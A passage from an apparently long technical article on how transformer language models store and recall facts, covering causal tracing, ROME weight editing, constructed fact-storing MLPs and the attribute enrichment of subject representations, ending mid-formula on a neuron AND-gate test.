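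There may also be a simpler reason for the difference in factual recall. After a swap, all the other states at the subject's position encode another real landmark with its own city, which counteracts the effect of the restored outputs. Noise does not introduce another landmark, so the same outputs could have a larger effect even if nothing else in the model had broken. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are illusory, and for addition and subtraction in GPT-J they found the reverse, with peaks up to four times sharper under swapping.

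Other methodological choices also affect the results. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of MLP outputs over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle ones. Under noise, the last token had 1.74 times as much effect when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as much when measured by the difference between the two answers' logits. Restoring several layers at once also exaggerates the peak. With windows of three, five and ten layers, it was 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, in which case the result applies to the window as a whole.

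Meng and colleagues had already checked whether their results depended on the details of the corruption. Noise matching the mean and covariance of real embeddings and noise from a uniform distribution both produced smaller effects, but these were still large enough to trace. They also corrupted the token after the subject to test whether the early site was simply the last corrupted position, and the effect stayed at the last subject token. Much weaker noise, of one standard deviation, barely reduced the answer's probability and left almost nothing to restore.

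These checks address the concern that the early site came from one particular way of adding noise, but every version still uses noise, so Zhang and Nanda's objection remains unanswered. It seems safest to base the claim that the subject determines the answer on the swapped prompts, and to treat the height of the peak at layer 15 as partly a product of the method.

### Other model families

Meng and colleagues obtained similar traces from GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although early attention at the last subject token was more important there than in GPT-2 XL. All of these models belong to the GPT family or closely resemble it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 17 models, including Meta's LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, using 100 correctly answered facts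 in each test.

GPT and LLaMA models mostly followed the familiar pattern, with the strongest effects in early MLPs at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had a strong effect, and in the smaller of these models it was stronger than the effect of the MLPs. A DeepSeek model built on LLaMA behaved like LLaMA. Some models differed from the rest of their family, such as GPT-2 Large, where early attention also contributed substantially.

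The researchers then repeated the freezing test on the layers where the effects were most concentrated. Its results disagreed with those from restoration:

| Model | Stronger early effect when restored | Effect lost with attention frozen | Effect lost with MLPs frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
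| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues conclude that freezing underestimates attention's role, because information can bypass a frozen layer. They therefore tried a third method, setting the outputs of attention or the MLPs to zero in five consecutive layers at the last subject token. They counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked words were related to the subject. In Qwen and Qwen-based DeepSeek models, zeroing early attention often greatly reduced this count, and they infer that these models store many of their facts in early attention.

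These results would fit about as well if early attention in Qwen delivers the name to the last subject token and the MLPs then look up the attributes. In that case, restoring a clean attention output would help a great deal, because it would supply an undamaged name. Freezing attention would reduce the effect only slightly, because the other subject tokens are noisy anyway. Zeroing attention would leave the MLPs without the full name, so fewer related words would appear. Freezing the MLPs would remove most of the effect, as it did in all four models in the table.

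A further result from Choe and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this reading. They repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, which have no name pieces to collect, and the difference between the families remained. But attention at a position can also read from its own position, so a restored attention output could still bring in a clean copy of the subject.

Nobody has explained why Qwen differs. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these separated the two groups. For example, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B use the same type of attention, yet their traces look different. The competing readings disagree about which part of the network processes the subject, but the subject tokens matter in every family.

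### Models that read in both directions

In GPT-style models, the last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name, which seems to explain the early site. Masked diffusion models provide a way to test that explanation. They learn to fill in masked words anywhere in a text, and every position can attend to every other, so "Space" also has access to "Needle".

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) applies causal tracing to two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and two autoregressive models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Park and Jo placed eight mask tokens after each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs. In Qwen and Dream, early attention also contributed. This similarity makes sense because Dream's training began from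 Qwen's weights. Park and Jo treat the attention contribution as secondary, so their account of Qwen is closer to the original pattern than Choe and colleagues' account is.

The effect was weaker in the diffusion models. When the clean model gave a fact a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, restoring the best state recovered 78% of the lost probability in LLaMA and 14% in LLaDA. For facts with a probability above 0.9, it recovered 86% and 49%, respectively. These comparisons hold the models' confidence roughly constant, so low confidence cannot explain the gap. Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

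They also tested the location without noise, by setting MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in windows of ten layers. The layers where this did the most damage closely matched the traces, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a trace of LLaDA that corrupts the input with mask tokens, which appear throughout the model's training. Restoring the MLPs at the subject scored 0.917 for layers 0 to 8 and 0.207 for layers 18 to 25. The early site is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of unfamiliar inputs, at least in LLaDA.

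The order in which a model processes tokens therefore can't fully explain why the last subject token matters. Dream might have inherited this pattern from Qwen, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that the first subject token matters almost as much as the last in mT5, a multilingual model whose encoder also processes text in both directions.

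### Spoken prompts

A model can also receive the subject's name as audio. SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 with further training on speech, converts audio into discrete tokens and processes them much as it does text. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) used a speech synthesiser to turn the standard tracing prompts into audio. They kept the prompts that the model could answer at least approximately, used an alignment program to locate the subject's name in the audio, and added noise there.

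With written prompts, SpiritLM's traces were nearly identical to those of its text-only predecessor. With spoken prompts, the indirect effects were much smaller and more diffuse, though some effect remained around the subject in both the MLPs and attention. Modica and colleagues suggest that the model's training on speech did not fully connect spoken names to the recall mechanism it had learned from text. They caution that noise in the setup, or imprecise matching between speech tokens and words, could also explain the weaker effects. A separate speech recogniser got 19% of the words in the synthetic audio wrong, and names are especially hard to transcribe.

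The format may also contribute, because a spoken name usually takes up many more tokens than a written one, so restoring a single state probably recovers less of the name. A small indirect effect means only that no single state was enough to recover the answer, which may still depend heavily on the whole name.

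## What it means for a fact to be stored in the weights

Causal tracing varies the prompt and keeps the weights fixed. Model editing does the opposite: the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed, changes the weights from θ to θ′, and compares the two versions of the model. If the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris, the measurement is

edit effect = P("Paris" | prompt, θ′) − P("Paris" | prompt, θ)

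The third premise requires a change that has a large effect on this prompt and almost none on prompts about other landmarks. Making such a selective change requires a theory of how an MLP could store a fact.

### Two ways to read an MLP as a memory

An MLP's first matrix, W_in, has one row for each neuron, and its second matrix, W_out, has one column for each neuron. If k_n is the row for neuron n and v_n is its column, the MLP turns an input x into

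c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + c_3 v_3 + … , where c_n = σ(k_n · x)

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this is almost the same formula as a key-value memory, which compares a query with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the matching values. The hidden state x is the query, and the coefficient c_n is large when x matches the key k_n. They conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours the words that usually follow the pattern. In their experiments, people could interpret the patterns, which were shallow in the lower layers and more related to meaning in the upper ones.

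In the simplest version of this view, each fact has its own neuron. MLPs typically have four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). GPT-2 XL therefore has 6,400 MLP neurons per layer and 307,200 in total, so on this view its MLPs could hold at most 307,200 facts.

Meng and colleagues treat the MLP as a linear associative memory instead, an idea from the early 1970s. The key is now the whole list of 6,400 coefficients that the subject produces, written k, and the value is the vector W_out k that the layer adds to the hidden state. A simple recipe for storing pairs of keys and values in a single matrix W is to add up their products:

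W = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + v_3 k_3ᵀ + …

Multiplying by the key k_1 retrieves

W k_1 = v_1 (k_1 · k_1) + v_2 (k_2 · k_1) + v_3 (k_3 · k_1) + …

If all the keys have length one and are at right angles, only v_1 remains. If some keys overlap, the result also contains part of their values, which engineers call cross-talk. Such a memory spreads each fact, including the one about the Space Needle, over the whole matrix rather than storing it in a single number. The facts stay separate only to the extent that their keys differ.

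### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues turned this view into an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, which works in three steps.

1. To find the key k′, they run the model on the subject's name after various short random texts, record the neuron coefficients at the last subject token in the chosen layer, and average them.
2. To find the value v′, they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the search penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
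3. They change W_out so that it maps k′ to v′ exactly, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀ k′)

Λ is proportional to the difference between the desired output and the current one. C records which directions keys usually point in, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row. In GPT-2 XL, the column and row contain 8,000 numbers in total, but their product can change all 10.24 million entries of W_out.

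A memory with two-number keys and two-number values shows the risk. Suppose the first number of the output is a score for Seattle and the second is a score for Paris, and W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), and Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle, has the key (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying either key by W gives (1, 0), so the output is Seattle for both.

To move the Space Needle, set v′ = (0, 1). If C is the identity matrix, the denominator is 1 and

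Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

W′ has the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). The Space Needle's key now gives (0, 1), as intended. But the key for Pike Place Market gives (0.4, 0.6), so the market's stored location has also changed to Paris. Its key has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited key, so its output changed by 0.6 times as much. Only keys at right angles to the edited one, such as (0, 1), give the same output as before.

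In general, a key k receives the fraction (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′) of the edit, so C can reduce the damage. Suppose the sample text gives the direction of Pike Place Market's key four times the weight of the direction at right angles to it. The fraction then falls from 0.6 to about 0.21, and the market's output becomes roughly (0.79, 0.21), which still places it in Seattle. The formula protects directions that ordinary text uses heavily, but an obscure neighbour with a similar key could still move along with the Space Needle. Success on the edited prompt is therefore weak evidence that an edit worked as intended until someone has also checked the neighbours.

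### How ROME scores on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues ran this check on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 CounterFact records. Efficacy is the percentage of records for which the model gives the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

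| Version of GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

In the unedited row, which is the baseline, the model already preferred the false answer in about a fifth of cases. ROME raised this to every case while lowering the neighbourhood score by only 2.7 points. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts one layer's weights until the model produces the new answer, changed the target fact just as reliably but also made the model answer wrongly for most neighbours. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected the neighbours but made the edit less effective on reworded prompts. The knowledge neurons method, which looks for individual neurons linked to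 a fact and alters their weights, hardly changed the answers. This is some evidence against the idea that each fact has its own neuron, though the method may have picked the wrong neurons.

The scores compare only two answers, and the gaps in probability between those answers vary more than the scores do. After an edit, the false answer was on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the true one on the original prompt, and 62.7 points more probable on reworded prompts. For neighbours, the true answer was only 5.0 points more probable before the edit and 4.2 points after it. Since this gap was small even before the edit, the test would miss some damage to facts for which the model strongly favours the true answer.

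Edits can also be checked by having the model write free text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, though the edit never mentioned vaccines. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy and astrophysics, the same mistake it had made before the edit. With two of the competing methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's texts with those from constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's as more consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

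The third premise therefore holds fairly well for GPT-2 XL. Changing one matrix can alter the model's answer about one subject, across different wordings of the question, while leaving most answers about similar subjects unchanged.

However, the edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. In the clerk's table from the earlier example, one edit is enough, because crossing out "Seattle" in the Space Needle's row also changes which landmarks a reader finds by searching the table for Seattle. An associative memory needs two edits because the reversed sentence starts from another key. ROME therefore changes a link from a subject to an answer, not a record that the model can look up from either end.

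### Edits that succeed in the wrong place

Meng and colleagues also used editing to test their conclusions from causal tracing. They applied ROME at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, with the best generalisation at layer 18, which roughly matches the early site. When they edited attention in late layers instead, the model repeated the new answer but did not generalise it. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers store the facts.

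This comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the match also holds for individual facts. If tracing shows where the model stores a particular fact, editing that fact should work better at layers with a large tracing effect than at layers with a small one.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they computed the share of the lost probability that tracing restored, using windows of five MLP layers and taking the largest effect at any token. They then applied ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

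rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

A score of 1 means the edited model gives the false answer a probability of 1. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues next used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so once the layer is known, tracing adds a tenth of a percentage point.

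Many individual edits also succeeded far from the traced site. For many facts, tracing effects peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6. It scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

Scores this high weaken the regression somewhat. If nearly every edit succeeds outside layer 28, most of the variation probably comes from the failures at that layer, leaving little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the edits on reworded prompts or neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset or another localisation method. They also tried editing methods whose success varied more.

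Another possible explanation is that adding a false fact is the wrong task. Someone who wants to write a new entry may not need to know where the old one is, but someone who wants to erase it presumably does. Hase and colleagues therefore tested five tasks, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- make the model answer "Sweden";
- make it give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy;
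- make "Spain" less probable;
- make "Spain" more probable;
- make it answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy.

They combined these with four editing methods: ROME, a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, leaving 41.5% that tracing could have explained. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in the last task, which closely resembles causal tracing but has little practical use. It was nearly useless for erasing "Spain", the task where knowing the location ought to matter most.

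Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the last subject token as the best position to edit. They tentatively explain their other findings by suggesting that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact, citing evidence that a transformer's layers can be swapped with little effect. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers does serious damage, so they find their own explanation surprising. Their experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

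### Written, stored and read

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate three claims about a layer: an experimenter can write a fact into it, the original fact was stored in it, and the unedited model reads the fact from it.

ROME is very good evidence that an experimenter can write a fact into a middle MLP, but weak evidence that the original fact was stored there. An edit could leave "Seattle" stored elsewhere in the model and add an override that produces "Paris" whenever the question is about the Space Needle. The model would then give a new answer about the Space Needle and its usual answers about everything else, even though the original fact was unchanged. ROME finds its new value by searching for whatever vector produces "Paris", so it could easily be adding an override of this kind.

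The same problem applies to the machine that added a secret number k to every landmark's number. If someone gave it an exception for the Space Needle, it would pass the test because its other answers would stay the same, even though it had no separate entry for the Space Needle before the edit. A selective edit therefore shows that the edited weights hold something specific to the subject, but not that the original weights did.

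An edit also does not show that the unedited model reads the fact from that layer. The experiment that froze the middle MLPs is better evidence because it used the original weights, but its results are averages over many facts.

The third premise is about the weights as a whole, so it doesn't require the fact to be stored in a particular place. A model's probabilities depend only on the tokens and the parameters, so if nobody could work out the answer from the tokens, the parameters must supply the link, even if no one can say in which layer. The objection from Hase and colleagues therefore undermines the claim that a particular MLP layer holds a fact much more than the claim that the weights hold it.

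Facts are also largely arbitrary. No short rule gives the cities of thousands of buildings, so a model that answers correctly about most of them must have some equivalent of separate entries. If the answers were completely arbitrary, the weights would need to hold at least K log₂ V bits, because there are V^K ways to assign V possible answers to K keys. For CounterFact's 21,919 records and 749 answers, this comes to about 209,000 bits, or 26 kilobytes. Real facts need less, because a name often makes some answers more likely than others. A single W_out matrix in GPT-2 XL has 10.24 million parameters, so one layer has enough capacity to store these facts.

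### Building an MLP to hold given facts

Capacity alone does not show that an MLP can use its parameters efficiently enough. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) address this question by building MLPs instead of analyzing trained ones. They start with a list of keys, a list of values and an arbitrary assignment between them, then calculate weights that store the assignment. The MLP stores a fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value. This is the same condition as the correct word having the highest score in a language model.

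Their MLP consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each key into a short code, whose length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of values. To build the encoder, they choose one of its matrices at random and solve a system of linear equations for another. With enough neurons, this system has a solution for almost any set of keys. The decoder then expands the code into a full-length vector. The codes can be short because a random projection to a few dimensions usually preserves enough of the geometry to tell the values apart.

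The number of parameters grows in proportion to

ρ⁻² K log V

where ρ measures how easy the value vectors are to separate. If ρ doesn't shrink as the set of facts grows, this matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. The guarantee for the best earlier construction had log¹² V in place of log V. In experiments with random vectors, the new MLPs needed between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier ones, though still about 20 times more than MLPs trained in the usual way. Dugan and colleagues also cite several studies which found that trained language models store facts at the theoretically optimal rate, again up to a constant.

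They then put a finished MLP into a one-layer transformer, froze the MLP's weights and trained the rest of the model. Each input contained one key among meaningless tokens, and the model had to output the matching value. To check where the answers came from, they replaced the MLP with one that held different facts, keeping the prompts and all other weights the same. The transformer gave the new answers with more than 99% accuracy. This is an unusually clean example of the third premise, because only the MLP changed and the answers changed with it. Since they built the MLP to hold these facts, they also know that the facts are stored in the MLP as well as read from it.

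But the transformer used the MLP in this way only after several changes to its design. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues removed the residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP, and fixed some of the attention matrices so that training could not store the facts there instead. GPT-2 XL has no such restrictions. The experiment shows that an MLP can carry facts for a transformer, but the precautions suggest that without them, training may store facts elsewhere.

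Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, improved the construction and proved that any MLP is equivalent to an associative memory, as long as the example inputs are varied enough. If φ(x) is the list of neuron coefficients for input x, S is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over F example inputs x_i, and y_i is the MLP's output for x_i, then for every input z

MLP(z) = (1/F) × sum over i of y_i · φ(x_i)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z)

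The last factor measures how similar z is to an example, just as ROME's formula determines how much an edit affects a neighbour.

This theorem holds for any sufficiently varied set of examples, including ones that were not in the training data, because averaging y_i φ(x_i)ᵀ gives W_out S and multiplying by S⁻¹ cancels S. Being able to describe an MLP as a memory of certain examples is therefore no evidence that it learned them.

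The more informative results concern cross-talk. For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues show that the correct value beats every competitor by at least

1 − (constant) × √( F log F / (m d) )

where F is now the number of facts, m the number of neurons and d the length of the vectors. The second term is the cross-talk, and it grows as more facts share the same weights. Keeping the whole expression above zero takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F. Inside a transformer, a margin just above zero isn't enough, because attention delivers a slightly inaccurate key, and the inaccuracy increases with the number of distracting tokens.

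Replacing the whole MLP also works as an editing method. In a one-layer model trained on synthetic sentences about books and authors, Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts and gave each method a single score covering the edited facts, the unedited facts and reworded prompts. Swapping in a new MLP scored 0.999, while the best existing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. Perplexity on the other words rose by only 2%. But building the new MLP requires a complete list of the facts the old one held, and nobody has such a list for a pretrained model.

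### Facts in the embeddings

The constructions above take the keys as given, so the facts have to be stored in the MLP. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training can also shape the embeddings. They conclude that each subject's embedding can hold all its attributes at once, and the MLP only has to select the one the prompt specifies.

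In their construction, the embedding of a subject is a row of blocks, one for each relation. For a landmark, one block might encode the city, another the architect and a third the year of opening. The MLP receives this vector together with the relation and suppresses every block except the one for that relation. With N subjects and R relations, the embedding dimension and the MLP width are both about R log N. If the MLP worked as a lookup table, its width would grow with N × R. The new arrangement moves the facts from the MLP into the embedding table, which has a row for every subject, so the total number of parameters doesn't fall by much.

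To test whether training produces this arrangement, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, embeddings of 128 numbers were enough for perfect recall. When they froze the embeddings at random values, the model needed at least 512. A linear map for each relation could read almost every attribute from the trained embeddings, but from the frozen ones it did no better than chance.

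Their most telling experiment reverses the MLP swap in Dugan and colleagues' transformer, where the answers changed with the MLP while the embeddings stayed the same. They froze the trained MLP, generated a new set of random facts, and calculated new subject embeddings to encode them. With these embeddings and no further training, the model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly.

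The models' mistakes also fit this account. When the embeddings were too small to hold everything, 78% to 84% of errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as when a model asked for the Space Needle's city names its architect. The rate expected by chance is 0.37%. At similar accuracy, these errors made up 84% of all errors with trained embeddings and 39% with frozen ones.

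Embeddings are parameters, so a model that keeps its facts there still satisfies the third premise, but it is a counterexample to the narrower claim that facts must be in the MLPs. The result is another reason to reserve the word "trigger" for tokens, because a subject's token is only an index into the embedding table, while the vector it selects might contain the answer. In such a model, adding noise to the subject's embedding, as causal tracing does, would damage the stored fact as well as the name.

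It is less clear how far this applies to pretrained models, because a multi-token name such as "Space Needle" has no row of its own in the embedding table. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that for such names the structure may form in the hidden states of later layers. They tested this on five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They trained linear maps to predict the answer's output vector from the hidden state at the last subject token, then applied the maps to new subjects and scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right word always comes first.

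For facts about people, the score was 0.44 at the embedding and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually between half and four fifths of the way through the model. Some of the 0.44 probably reflects what a surname reveals about nationality or language. These results are only correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not show which weights put the attributes there.

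## How the subject's representation is filled with attributes

An edit can change a model's answer without revealing how the unedited model produced the original one. The first half of the fourth premise is that the unedited model reads the answer out of its weights. If it does this at the last subject token, the state at "Needle" should start with little information about Seattle and gain it over successive layers. Geva and colleagues found such a process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and called it enrichment.

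### Counting attributes

Projecting the state at the last subject token onto the vocabulary often gives a recognisable list of words. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top words include "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25, and "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" at layer 35.

To measure this over many subjects, Geva and colleagues needed a way to decide which words are related to a subject. People often disagree in such judgements, so they used Wikipedia instead:

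1. They searched English Wikipedia for the subject's name and took the 100 best-matching paragraphs.
2. They kept only paragraphs with the exact name in the text or title, so that a search for the 2020 Summer Olympics would not bring in paragraphs about the 2004 games.
3. They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters.

For GPT-2 XL, this left an average of 58 paragraphs and 1,154 candidate tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the share of a state's 50 top-ranked tokens that are among the candidates.

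At the last subject token, the rate rises through the layers and approaches 50% in the upper layers of both models. About 25 of the 50 words are then candidates, whereas 50 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would include about one. In the middle and upper layers, the rate is much lower at the first subject token, the token after the subject, and the end of the prompt.

A word can count as an attribute because it appears in a paragraph that mentions the subject, even if it is not true of the subject. A high rate is therefore good evidence that the state encodes the right topic, but it does not show that it encodes the answer to a particular question. For example, a state at "Needle" that favoured "tower", "observation" and "elevator" would score well even if it did not favour "Seattle".

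### Where the attributes come from

The attributes could come from the embeddings of the name's tokens, from attention or from the MLPs. Some are already in the embeddings, since a token like "iPod" in "iPod Classic" is informative by itself. When Geva and colleagues projected each token's embedding separately and took the best token in each name, the average rate was 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. But when they averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a name, the rate was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, not far above the 2.3% expected from random words, and 11.5% in GPT-J. Most of the enrichment must therefore happen later.

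Setting the output of the early MLPs to zero at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88% on average. Doing the same to the attention output reduced it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

Some of the 88% loss may come from layers that were still running, because later MLPs receive an abnormal input when the earlier ones are missing. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of attributes that those ten layers hold. But both interventions removed the same number of layers, so the gap between them is fair evidence that the MLPs add most of the attributes to the subject's representation.

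Geva and colleagues also looked at what individual MLP neurons add. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, one of the main contributors in layer 4 is a neuron whose column of W_out favours "violin", "opera", "composer" and "Orchestra". For the ice hockey player Brett Hull, a neuron in the same layer favours "League", "Hockey" and "NHL". Training fixed these columns, so the words they favour are the same for every prompt. However, these words would suit almost any composer or hockey player. Geva and colleagues found the neurons by inspection and did not measure how common such neurons are.

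All these results depend on projecting states and weights onto the vocabulary, which is least accurate in early layers. So the attributes rate could rise because later states are easier to read, even if early states contain just as many attributes. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely to explain the whole trend. The rate is low at the embeddings and is still rising in the last few layers, where projection is more accurate.

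Their reply is reasonable for the overall rise, but it doesn't fully defend the ablation results. Removing ten MLPs might change how the state encodes its attributes as well as how many it encodes, and either change would appear as a loss in the projection. A better test would check whether the model can still use the attributes, or read them with a method fitted to the specific layer.

The roles of attention and MLPs also vary between models, as they did in causal tracing. When Choe and colleagues repeated the ablation, they also accepted words similar in meaning to a candidate, because larger models often phrase things differently from Wikipedia. The results differed even within the LLaMA family. LLaMA-3.1-8B depended on its early MLPs, while LLaMA-3.2-3B showed a clear drop when they ablated its early attention.

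As with the traces of Qwen, attention may be assembling the name for the MLPs to look up. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* tests the two together in the diffusion model LLaDA. Restoring attention in the first layer alone gave an indirect effect of 0.238, restoring the next eight MLPs alone gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943. No single MLP had an effect much above 0.03. These figures are consistent with the MLPs depending on attention's output, but they don't establish it, since the two separate effects add up to slightly more than the joint one.

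### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is a narrower study that separates assembling the name from looking up its attributes more cleanly. It examines how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The study used 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football, and the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50% for each of them. Each prompt began with an example about golf to indicate the kind of answer expected without favouring any of the three sports.

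The sports that athletes play suit this question because there is hardly any rule for working them out from the athletes' names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan did. The model has to combine the first name and surname before it can find the sport.

The Google DeepMind team found that attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token. For two-token names, they could replace this stage with the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname, with only a modest loss of accuracy. The sum identifies the athlete, but the sport is not easy to read from it.

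MLPs 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a state from which a linear classifier can read the sport. The team built the classifier without training, using the weights of an attention head that reads the sport later in the model, so it measures information in the form that the model uses. By layer 6, the classifier was right for about 90% of the athletes, while guessing would be right for about a third.

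Two further experiments showed that the lookup needs little else. The classifier's accuracy fell only slightly when the model received just the athlete's name, without the golf example or any mention of sport. It also fell only slightly when the team replaced the outputs of all attention layers from layer 2 onward with their averages. With both changes at once, the classifier reached 85% accuracy at layer 6, and up to 94% with more layers.

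This is better evidence for enrichment than the attributes rate. In the reduced version, only the MLPs at the last name token add anything to its representation after layer 1. Their outputs depend only on the name and their own weights, and the name doesn't determine the sport. The weights must therefore supply most of the information the classifier uses at layer 6. The embeddings supply some of it too, since a classifier trained on them does better than chance, probably because some athletes have distinctive surnames.

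The input also has to reach these MLPs in a form they respond to. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares language models with vision-language models, where the subject can be an image instead of a name. The language models underlying three LLaVA systems have the early site at the subject's tokens. When given images, the LLaVA systems have only the later site at the end of the prompt, but Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have both sites. A model may therefore contain weights that can look up a subject but fail to use them when the subject arrives in an unsuitable form.

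### Looking for the neurons responsible

Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain the lookup neuron by neuron, and here they largely failed. They began with the simplest mechanism they could think of, in which individual neurons act as logical AND gates. If a neuron's input is 1 for the first name Michael and 1 for the surname Jordan, then

output = max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1)

is positive only when both are present. The neuron could then add everything the model associates with Michael Jordan in one step. To make this efficient, each neuron would respond to many names and each name would activate many neurons.

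If this were right, MLPs 2 to 6 should work independently of one another, and the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The Google DeepMind team tested both predictions. Blocking the influence of one MLP on the next significantly reduced performance, so later layers build on the output of earlier ones. The team also disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

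A third test measured how much each neuron behaves like an AND gate. If a(…) is its average activation, then

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(other first name, Jordan) − a(Michael, other surname) + a(other first name, other surname)

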